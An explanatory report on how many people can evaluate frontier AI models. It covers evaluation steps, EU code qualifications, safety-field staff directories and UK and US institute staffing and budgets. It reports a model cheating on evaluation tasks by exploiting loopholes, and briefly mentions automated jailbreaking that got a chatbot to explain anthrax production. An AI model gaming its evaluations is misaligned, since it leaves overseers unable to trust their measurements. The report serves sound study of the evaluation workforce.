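# How Many People Are Qualified to Evaluate Frontier AI Systems

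## What makes someone qualified, and what a count has to decide

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators are the people who design, run or interpret these tests. Some work for the companies that build the models, and others work for government institutes, nonprofits or small testing firms. Governments and companies increasingly rely on their findings, but there is no register or census of evaluators.

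Estimates of how many people are qualified can reasonably run from about a hundred to many thousands, and much of that spread comes from how "qualified" is defined. A dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, tests whether a model could help someone cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A count of only the people who could lead every part of such a test will fall near the bottom of the range. Adding the security testers, microbiologists and machine-learning engineers who could contribute after some months of preparation will quickly bring the count past a thousand.

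### One evaluation, step by step

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation is a useful case because the computing went fine and the problems were in interpreting the results.

An evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of how harm would come about. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls this "risk modelling" and defines it as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The code is voluntary, and developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following it. Building a threat model requires knowledge of the field in which the harm would happen and some feel for how an attacker thinks. For a biological weapon, that means knowing which laboratory steps amateurs fail at. METR's tests concern a more general danger, a model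 that can work for long stretches by itself. The code lists both autonomous operation and the automation of AI research among its sources of risk.

Evaluations also need task designers, who have to know a subject well enough to write a problem that occupies a professional for a day and to guess how a model might score well without doing the work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Each task needs a human completion time for comparison. The tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, which is why METR must build new ones as models improve, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

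Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with better tools, so poor elicitation gives false reassurance. Evaluators usually adjust how much computing the model can use on an answer, the software around it, the tools it can call, its prompts, and any extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices on these points with the EU code. It records methods such as flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and "pass@5" scoring, which gives a model five attempts at a task and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

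OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails). It also provided access to the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Using these well takes practical machine-learning engineering skill and recent experience with similar models. The EU code requires evaluators to be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, so the standard rises as those people improve.

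Then the model has to run as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command, receiving the result and choosing the next command, inside software that evaluators call a harness. Many such runs need isolated machines, spending limits and complete logs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Hawk, a platform METR built to run evaluations at very large scale in the cloud and released as open source for others to use, including at least one government unit. This work is infrastructure engineering, and a person can be excellent at it without knowing anything about pathogens.

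After the runs, someone reads the transcripts. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, by breaking the rules of tasks or exploiting loopholes in them, more often than any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. To decide whether a run counts as cheating, the reader has to work out what the task's author intended and what the model did. This requires a competent, patient programmer.

The statistics depend on those decisions. METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model completes it half the time. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours for the same attempts, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The longest tasks in the suite take people roughly a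 day, so the larger figure extrapolates far past anything METR tested, and METR regards it as outside the range where its test is reliable. A statistician on an evaluation team has to notice when a result depends this much on a scoring rule or extrapolates this far. The EU code's list for this step includes adequate sample sizes, statistical power, control of confounding variables and repeated runs under different conditions.

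The last step is to write the judgment. METR had received sensitive information, so OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR still told readers that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. An evaluator at this stage has to write plainly for officials and executives and resist giving them a firmer number than the runs support.

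### What employers and regulators ask for

CAISSI, the AI testing center in the US Commerce Department, advertised for a member of its Frontier Assessment team when it was still called CAISI. The duties cover a good part of the sequence above. The recruit would develop and run evaluations of American and foreign systems, including tests of models as agents, conduct machine-learning experiments, maintain the software and brief officials. The notice describes joint work with other teams on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which suggests that CAISSI does not expect its evaluation engineers to have all of that knowledge themselves.

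The formal requirements are much looser than the duties. At the lower of two grades, an applicant needs one year of specialized experience, which means understanding machine learning or software engineering, having done AI research or built software systems, and having worked in a technical team. The higher grade requires advanced expertise and experience leading teams. Education cannot substitute for experience at either grade. Neither grade requires an applicant to have evaluated a model, and a great many ordinary software engineers would pass. The hiring official still chooses among those who pass, so the minimum is a weak guide to who gets the job. It would also be a poor basis for a count, because so many people meet it.

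In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the same EU code, the standard applies to teams, which must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. As signs of expertise the code gives three alternatives:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
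- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience where the field is new

These would produce very different totals. Any virologist with a doctorate satisfies the first for biological risk. The second picks out a small community, most of whom probably know one another's work. External evaluators must also be skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations, as well as expert in the risk. If a developer finds nobody suitable after searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without external evaluators as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account.

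### The team as the unit

Very few people can do every part of an evaluation, from the threat model to the final text, and an audit requires even more expertise because auditors also examine a developer's records, security and decisions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Because such people are scarce, they propose assembling them from several organizations under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes such audits, described these "dream teams" to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. A team might include people from an audit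 firm, a company that does penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into computer systems) and an AI safety nonprofit, and perhaps an academic.

This is a sensible way to do audits, but it complicates a headcount. Three of Brundage's four sources are large existing professions, so including them makes the number of people who could take part in an audit much larger. The number of audits that can happen at once may barely increase, because it depends on the role that is hardest to fill. If a team needs k people in a given role and n such people exist, there are enough for n/k teams, and the smallest of these ratios across roles sets the limit.

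Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 suitable auditors, 400 penetration testers, 300 academics and 40 people who are good at elicitation, and that each team needs one academic and two of each of the others. The headcount is 1,740, but the 40 people who are good at elicitation limit the number of simultaneous teams to 20, which would occupy 140 people. Another 1,000 penetration testers would raise the headcount by more than half without adding a team. Ten more people who are good at elicitation would allow five more teams.

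The ratios are not fixed in practice. One elicitation specialist could advise several teams, and Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work in an audit, partly so that they learn. They also see academic researchers as a large source of recruits who already have many of the technical skills. Even so, a count of people who could join a team is nearly useless without a breakdown by role. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding regular measurement of total audit capacity, by several metrics, and of its growth rate.

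### Whether many evaluators can replace a few

The team argument treats people within a role as interchangeable. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that they are not. Their subject is the benchmark, a standard set of test items on which developers compare models. An item separates strong models from one another only if its difficulty lies close to what the best models can manage. They write an item's discriminating power as

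d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal. The last term, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, for instance because it leaked into training data. As c rises, easy items stop distinguishing between models, and someone has to write harder ones.

Esposito and Zhang argue that someone who writes evaluations needs deep knowledge of a field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They call the few people who have all four the "evaluative 1%". They claim that ten thousand less expert evaluators can't replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the larger group would mostly write test items that are easy or moderately difficult.

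Very little of what matters for a headcount rests on data. The paper states that evaluator ability follows a roughly log-normal distribution, with a few people far above the rest, but it does not measure anyone's ability. It also assumes that the cost of writing an item rises more and more steeply with difficulty. Its data are on pay, and come from micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation work. They cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after controls for field, credentials and experience.

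That is decent evidence that buyers pay extra for difficult expert work, but it does not cover people who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A pay premium also cannot show how many weaker workers it would take to match a stronger one. Esposito and Zhang say it is still an open question how an evaluator's credentials relate to the difficulty of the resulting items.

The claim about ten thousand and a hundred is also close to true by definition. If "less expert" means unable to write an item at the frontier, then no number of such people will write one. A census would need to count the people just under that threshold who could cross it with training or with the right colleague. The colleague matters because the paper's 1% includes only people who have all four skills themselves, while a team can pair a virologist with somebody who knows how models fail. The argument is also limited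 to writing test items, which is one step of an evaluation. Esposito and Zhang accept that scale matters for routine labeling and broad coverage. Their paper gives good reason to distrust raw headcounts, but it doesn't provide a factor for correcting them.

### The choices behind a number

The count depends most on whether it covers a narrow or a wide pool. The narrow pool is people whose main job is now evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities or behavior. The wide pool adds those who could do the work after weeks or months of preparation. The wide pool has no clear boundary because the preparation needed depends on the role. An experienced penetration tester might be able to help with a cyber evaluation within weeks but need far longer before leading one.

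A count can measure either people or working time. Headcount counts each person once, while full-time equivalents (FTE) count two people who work half-time as one. Headcount better indicates how many experts a government could call in an emergency, and FTE better indicates how much testing gets done in a year. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. A specialist working half-time would need about eight weeks to put in that much time.

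A person's current job doesn't reliably show how well they can evaluate frontier AI systems. A former evaluator who now works on a commercial product may be better at it than most people who hold the title, and a new recruit may hold the title while still learning. Counts tend to use job titles because outsiders can see them but can't see ability. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program that would certify ability, but it is still only a proposal.

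A large total can include hardly anyone who understands chemical weapons. Separate counts for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control show gaps like this, but they cannot be added to get a total, because the engineers who run agents may work in all three risk areas and would be counted three times.

Last, someone employed as an evaluator may not be available to whoever needs one. A third-party evaluator neither built the model nor works for the company that did, so a developer's own staff cannot fill that role for its models. Even after people leave a developer, equity in the company can give them a conflict of interest. Many frontier AI experts hold such equity, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and ask everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

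An invented nonprofit with nine staff shows how far these choices can pull a number apart.

| Staff member | Evaluation work (FTE) | Narrow pool | Wide pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation lead | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Engineer who runs agent tests | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Biologist, half-time, evaluations only | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Cybersecurity specialist, half-time, evaluations only | 0.5 | yes | yes |
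| Machine-learning researcher, mostly on other projects | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Penetration tester who serves other clients | 0 | no | yes |
| Software engineer on an unrelated product | 0 | no | yes |
| Policy analyst | 0 | no | no |
| Office manager | 0 | no | no |
| **Total** | **3.2** | **4** | **7** |

The organization has seven, four, or 3.2 evaluators, depending on the definition. It has one biological risk specialist, who works half-time. Someone compiling a directory from the nonprofit's website would probably see nine names with job titles but no hours.

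## Counts built from directories of AI safety organizations

Most public headcounts that include evaluators cover the wider field of AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Several people have listed the field's organizations and estimated the staff of each. Most of those staff do not evaluate models, so counting evaluators requires separating them from the rest.

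Stephen McAleese has made two of these counts. In 2022, he estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs as of September 2025. For each organization, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, including the people associated with that work, then chose a number he calls an intuitive guess. For AI companies, he relied on research agendas and publications, and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

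The 2022 and 2025 counts cover slightly different groups of people. The 2022 count includes about 80 people who worked outside the listed organizations and were found by going through a research forum's authors. The 2025 technical list has entries for only two individual researchers. The 2025 non-technical list is broad and includes 20 FTEs at the protest group Pause AI and 50 at the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. That breadth probably explains some of the rise from 100 to 500 non-technical FTEs.

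### The evaluators in the list

McAleese gives each technical organization a single category. Three are in "Evals": METR, with 31 FTEs; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, among other things, with 19; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, with 50. Together they have 100 of the 604 FTEs at active technical organizations, or about 17%.

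Some of those 100 people do work other than evaluation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a directory arranged by research topic, lists UK AISI under both evaluations and AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. Any organization of this size also has managers and administrators. If a third of the staff at the three organizations do other work, the figure falls to 67.

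Some evaluators are listed under other labels. The five groups labeled "AI security" (Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI, Gray Swan AI and Palisade Research) have 21 FTEs between them, and work on attacking AI systems overlaps with testing whether a model's safeguards hold. Arb Research lists Apart Research, the Center for AI Safety and Cadenza Labs under evaluation topics, while McAleese lists them under general safety research or language-model safety, with 38 FTEs in all.

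Evaluators at the companies are harder to count. The list includes 90 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but doesn't label any of them "Evals". It puts Anthropic's 40 under interpretability, but Arb Research lists an alignment evaluations team and a "frontier red team" at Anthropic, and a team at Google DeepMind that works on evaluations and threat models. The table below assumes that half of the 90 evaluate models, which is a guess, and the total of 90 is also doubtful.

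| What the count includes | FTEs | Share of 604 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organizations labeled "Evals" | 100 | 17% |
| Plus organizations labeled "AI security" | 121 | 20% |
| Plus Apart Research, Center for AI Safety and Cadenza Labs | 159 | 26% |
| Plus half of the listed staff at four AI companies | 204 | 34% |

The third step is generous because it counts everyone at those three organizations as an evaluator. The list reasonably supports an estimate of between 70 and 200 FTEs, depending on how one interprets the labels.

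A few evaluators are not in the technical list. McAleese puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the non-technical list with 10 governance staff, although it runs technical tests of models. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, whose "Kinds of Intelligence" group Arb Research names for evaluation work, is also there, with 25 FTEs. UK AISI has 50 FTEs in the technical list and another 25 in the non-technical one. The most serious gap is in biology. No group in the technical list specializes in it, so a government can't use the list to estimate how many people could test a model for biological risk.

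### Errors in the list

The technical table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, which matches the accompanying text. The text counts 604 of these at organizations still active, since three organizations with 25 FTEs in total had closed by 2025. The 645 is left over from an earlier edition that listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. A commenter spotted the duplicate, and McAleese said he would remove it. The corrected table lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs.

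The tables and the text also differ in smaller ways. The technical table has 69 rows, but the total in the text is 70 organizations. The non-technical table has 45 rows and 489 FTEs, compared with 49 organizations and 500 FTEs in the text. These differences don't affect the "Evals" rows, and an error of a few percent matters little because every entry is a guess.

A bigger worry is that the guesses themselves may be too low. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30. Another was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he knew of only a few full-time safety teams at each, that he could be underestimating because both companies had grown quickly, and that his approach misses people who work on safety part of the time. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group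 with 10 FTEs in the list, put its technical staff at about 18.

These corrections are all upward, but people are more likely to write in about a figure that omits their colleagues than about one that is too high. The list also overcounts to some extent. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety account for 48 technical FTEs, and much of their work is training or hosting researchers who may work for another organization.

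### The growth curve

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. The same kind of fit gave growth of 24% a year for the number of technical organizations. The data do not support using the 21% rate to estimate that 100 evaluators in September 2025 had become about 121 a year later, because of how he filled in the figures for earlier years.

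He had staff estimates for 2025 and founding dates for the organizations, but no staff figures for the years between. So he gave each organization its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. The total for a year t is then

N(t) = sum of Fᵢ over the organizations open in year t

where Fᵢ is the 2025 estimate for organization i, or the listed figure if it has closed. Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in this series in 2010, the year it started. An organization that grew from 2 people to 50 contributes 50 throughout. The series can rise only when somebody founds a new organization, and growth inside existing ones disappears from it.

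This strongly affects the count of evaluators. The list gives 2023 as the founding year of METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, so the method counts no FTEs in the "Evals" category in 2022, and 100 in 2023 and every year after.

For the field as a whole, the method makes the early years too high and the growth rate too low. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people did this kind of research then, compared with about 50 in the series. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and attributed this to the constant staffing. Growth from 50 to 604 people in ten years averages 28% a year, but starting from 30 raises the average to 35%. Both rates are above the fitted 21%, which covers a longer period and is fitted to the inflated early values.

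Another commenter estimated the growth of the companies and researchers who make AI more capable at 30 to 40% a year and concluded that safety, at 21%, was growing a bit more slowly. The two rates might be about the same after correction for the early years.

McAleese's two counts can be compared more directly. They show about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, which implies growth of 26% a year. Some of that increase comes from better searching, since the second list includes groups that existed in 2022 but that he had not listed then. The field also grew substantially, since 243 of the 604 active FTEs are at organizations founded in 2023 or later.

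### The argument for a large undercount

One commenter challenged the list because McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but his 2025 series has more than 100 for the same year. The commenter suggested that each new edition may add people who had already been working in the field for years. If so, the current edition is also missing such people, and past revisions indicate roughly how many. The commenter estimated an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the true number of technical FTEs between about 900 and 1,200.

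McAleese thought the observation was a good one and offered two explanations. He had included more organizations, which fits the commenter's theory. He had also changed the way he reconstructed past years, which does not. In 2022 he had assumed that an organization starts with one person and grows in a straight line to its current size:

Fᵢ(t) = 1 + (Fᵢ − 1) × (t − sᵢ) / (2025 − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the founding year, and 2025 is the year of the count. This rule gives Google DeepMind 1 + 29 × 6/15 = 12.6 FTEs in 2016, while the newer method gives it 30.

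The 2025 table has all the founding dates, so we can check how much each explanation contributes. Applying the old straight-line rule to the new list, with the closing year in place of 2025 for organizations that have closed, gives about 34 FTEs in 2016, well below 50. The constant-staff rule gives 108 from the same rows. The change of method can therefore account for the whole upward revision for 2016, so the revision is not evidence that the list is missing people.

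The year 2022 is a better test because McAleese counted people at the time. He originally estimated 300 technical FTEs. The new list gives 386 for that year under the constant-staff rule and about 160 under the straight-line rule. These figures do not indicate a systematic undercount of 50 to 100%.

The list may still be well short of the true number. McAleese looked for organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, so the list leaves out a university researcher who tests language models full-time in a department that doesn't call its work AI safety. Readers also pointed to missing Chinese groups. McAleese acknowledged that he was counting people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field, and said he might add an "other" category.

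The 50 to 100% correction would raise the 100 "Evals" FTEs to 150 to 200, but applying it uniformly to evaluators would be a mistake. METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI are well known, so the count already includes them. The missing evaluators are more likely to be inside the companies, at small specialist firms, or in university groups with another label.

### A rival directory

A review by Arb Research, covering the year to 30 November 2025, estimates the number of people working on AI safety by research topic. Its compilers scanned papers, forum posts and social media, sorted about 800 links into topics, and gave most topics a range of full-time equivalents (FTEs). They describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry, though they asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts covering their own areas.

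Twelve of the topics come under evaluation:

| Topic | Estimated FTEs |
| --- | --- |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attacks on models) | 100+ |
| Deception | 30–80 |
| Situational awareness (whether a model can tell it is being tested, for example) | 30–70 |
| Scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own goals) | 30–60 |
| Other evaluations, such as honesty | 20–50 |
| Progress toward human-level AI | 10–50 |
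| Autonomy | 10–50 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 10–50 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 10–50 |
| Self-replication | 10–20 |
| Hidden messages in model output | 1–10 |

The low ends add up to 361, but that sum can count the same person more than once because Arb Research lets people and work appear under several topics. METR and Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, are each named under three of the twelve topics. If the average person appeared under two topics, the low ends would represent about 180 people, and if under three, about 120. The only total that needs no assumption about overlap is 100, the largest low end for a single topic.

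This looks like good agreement with the 100 in McAleese's "Evals" rows. I'd be wrong to call it independent confirmation, though.

Arb Research's list under capability evaluations begins with the same three organizations, METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research, so both estimates may rest on the same team pages.

The two directories also define the field differently. Arb Research leaves out most work on misuse, which would exclude many cybersecurity and biology evaluators. It includes academics who publish a benchmark but may never have tested an unreleased frontier model. Because it relies on public information, it will miss people whose findings stay inside a company or a government. It puts more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" on one topic outside evaluation, the routine training that makes commercial models behave as intended. That is nearly as many as McAleese counts in the whole technical field.

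Arb Research also estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, close to the fitted 21%, but it shows no calculation, so the agreement adds little support for the fitted rate. Neither directory appears to have a 2026 edition, and both leave out a year of hiring.

### Where "a few thousand" comes from

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger figure, estimating that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. The article starts from a 2025 analysis with a total of 1,100, which matches McAleese's 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. It says this may be an undercount because the analysis covers only organizations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It then raises the estimate to a few thousand without providing a list or a calculation.

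The larger figure is a judgment about how much McAleese missed, so it can't serve as a check on his count. The judgment is reasonable for the broad group it describes, which includes policy staff and campaigners. It would be a poor basis for estimating the number of evaluators, because there is no reason to think the people McAleese missed include the same share of evaluators as the people he counted. Applying the 9% share (100 out of 1,100) to, say, 3,000 people would give about 270 evaluators only if the shares were the same.

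The same organization stated its uncertainty more openly in an earlier estimate. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* put the number working directly on the problem at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Another 800 or so were in complementary roles, a figure that 80,000 Hours called highly uncertain. McAleese's 2025 totals have no interval, but one for evaluators alone would probably not be much narrower than the fivefold range for direct work.

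### What a directory can establish

A directory can show that certain organizations exist and roughly how large they are, which is enough to rule out some estimates. In September 2025 the dedicated evaluation organizations had around 100 staff in total, so more than a dozen people in the world do this work, but these organizations do not employ thousands.

A count built from a directory shows little about what the staff can do. The 31 FTEs at METR could include ten people who are good at elicitation or twenty-five, and how many evaluations METR can run at once depends on that number. The count also misses most of the wider pool of people with relevant skills, such as penetration testers at banks and virologists at hospitals, because their employers wouldn't be listed as AI safety organizations.

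The "Evals" subtotal also depends heavily on UK AISI, which supplies half of it. McAleese estimated that figure from outside the organization, as a round number. If the right figure were 100, the subtotal would rise to 150, a larger change than adding all five AI security groups. Correcting this entry would improve the count more than adding a dozen small groups that he missed.

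## Staffing figures of government institutes

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, whereas McAleese estimated 50. Replacing his estimate with the higher figure raises his "Evals" subtotal to over 150. The institute may have hired some of the extra people after he made his estimate.

There is much less evidence on staffing at other governments' institutes. The most useful evidence for CAISI, the American testing center, is a journalist's comparison with the British institute, which gives only an upper limit on CAISI's staff numbers.

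### How many people work at UK AISI

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website listed "100+ technical staff" and, separately, policy, operations and strategy teams. A month later DSIT (2026), the British science ministry, told Parliament in its annual report that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of "roughly 100 employees", which would leave almost no one for the non-technical teams.

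The official figure deserves more weight. The sentence in the annual report is from the permanent secretary, the civil servant who answers to Parliament for the ministry's accounts. The ministry presumably got the number from the institute, so the two official figures aren't independent. But both specify technical staff, and a reporter could easily shorten "100 technical staff" to "100 employees". Both descriptions could also be right, if some of the technical staff are contractors or on loan from other employers.

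The total number of staff is therefore uncertain. McAleese guessed that UK AISI had one non-technical employee for every two technical ones. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean a total of about 150. A total of 200 is possible, but only if the New York Times missed half the staff.

A member of Parliament could probably get the exact staffing figure by asking for it. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, has one about how many AI researchers worked in the ministry. The answer was 14, all in the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which later reported having over 30 technical staff and being on its way to 100. A House of Lords question from March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was about what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's "capacity, resources and global partnerships",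 which a minister can answer without giving a number.

The AI Security Institute's page on the government website now places it in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the British government. Anyone following the staffing figure through annual accounts will therefore also have to switch to the Cabinet Office's accounts.

### How many of the technical staff test models

"Technical" work at the institute includes more than testing. The institute's website gives seven examples of its research areas. Three of them (cyber misuse, safeguards and autonomy) mostly concern what a model can do or whether its protections work. Research on alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and on control combines measurement with the search for better methods. Work on human influence includes studies of how chatbots change people's political opinions. The seventh area, societal resilience, involves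 helping critical sectors adopt AI safely.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which analyzes the institute's evaluations since November 2023, lists at least 45 people. They include the chief scientist, the research director and Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. The list may include managers and editors who never ran a test, and it may omit testers, since the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Still, it suggests that dozens of people contribute to the testing, which is more consistent with the official figure than with the view that the institute is a large research laboratory with a small core of testers.

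With 100 technical staff, UK AISI would have about 67 testers if a third of them do other work, and 50 if half do. The public evidence doesn't show which share is closer to the truth.

### An upper limit for CAISSI

CAISSI's full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In July 2026, when it was still CAISI, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had "more than three times its staff". If UK AISI has U staff, CAISSI therefore has fewer than U/3:

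- fewer than about 33 if U is 100
- fewer than 50 if U is 150
- fewer than about 67 if U is 200

The upper limit on CAISSI's staff depends on which British figure Transformer used. The only widely cited official figure is for technical staff, so 100 is a reasonable guess. In that case, the limit of 33 covers everyone at CAISSI, including managers and policy staff. If Transformer used a figure for all of UK AISI, the limit is probably nearer 50.

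A lower limit is harder to find. Journalists tend to use the largest round number that fits, so a ratio above four would probably have been reported as "more than four times". If that is right, CAISSI had at least 25 people if UK AISI had 100, and at least 50 if it had 200. These minimums are weak evidence because they depend on an assumption about how journalists write. McAleese's list has 10 staff for CAISSI, well below either figure, but his estimate for UK AISI was also low.

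The ratio is also a few months old. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), from 8 November, calls the center "tiny" and says that it has lost staff and has no permanent leader. Departures can't have raised the headcount above the upper limit for July, but new hires could have. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Those three would be about a tenth of the staff if the center has around 30 people.

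The amount of testing an institute completes is a poor guide to its size. CAISI, which has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, while DSIT says UK AISI has tested more than 30 models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts evaluations and the other counts models. An evaluation can also be anything from an automated run of standard questions to weeks of attacks by specialists.

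Automation widens that range. When the New York Times visited UK AISI, four people were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests but complied after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. CAISSI has a similar system that uses evolutionary search to find attacks that work. Four people with such a tool can try far more attacks than forty people typing by hand, although someone still has to judge whether the model's answer would help an attacker.

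Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. That might reflect the difference in staff, but it might equally reflect what the companies chose to publish or what CAISSI told them in confidence. In June, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its own assessments, so its public record now understates its work.

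### Budgets and why they mislead

Press comparisons of the UK AISI and CAISI budgets look inconsistent. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The New York Times reports £360 million of government money for UK AISI and about $10 million for CAISI, which would make the British figure about 48 times as large.

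Most of the disagreement between the budget figures disappears once they cover the same period. UK AISI's annual budget is £66 million, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. That is 8.8 times the $10 million a year CAISI regularly receives from Congress. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. Split across two years, the loan adds $5 million a year and lowers the ratio to 5.9.

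The Associated Press may have rounded 8.8 to eight. It may instead have started from the £240 million that, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, the British government gave the institute in 2025. Spread over four years, that would be £60 million a year, or $80 million, which is eight times CAISI's $10 million. The ratio of 48 comes from dividing several years of British funding by one year of American funding.

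The $10 million is the better figure for estimating permanent staff, because an agency can't safely hire permanent employees with a two-year loan. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Even a correct budget ratio gives the wrong staff ratio. Someone who knew only that UK AISI had 100 staff and 5.9 times CAISI's money would estimate that CAISI had 17 people, or 11 using the ratio of 8.8. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

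The table below shows the spending per person implied by the staff limits, based on $88 million for UK AISI and $15 million for CAISSI.

| Assumed UK AISI staff | CAISSI staff at the limit | UK AISI budget per person | CAISSI budget per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 33 | $880,000 | $450,000 |
| 150 | 50 | $590,000 | $300,000 |
| 200 | 67 | $440,000 | $225,000 |

These budgets cover more than salaries. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's employees earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Even if 200 people all earned the maximum, their pay would total £29 million, less than half of the institute's budget. Employers' taxes and pensions would add to that, but a large part of the money goes to other things. For example, the institute has raised more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. A grant may pay for an evaluator at a university, who won't appear in the institute's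 headcount.

Some resources also don't appear in an institute's budget. UK AISI has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, while an institute that rents computers has to pay for them from the same budget as its staff. CAISSI can call on experts whose salaries other agencies pay.

New funding is an even weaker sign of how many people are at work now. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported on 24 October 2026 that UK AISI would get another £120 million. That would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but raise it by less than half if spread over four. The same package includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab's staff may have skills that UK AISI needs, but its stated task isn't testing frontier models.

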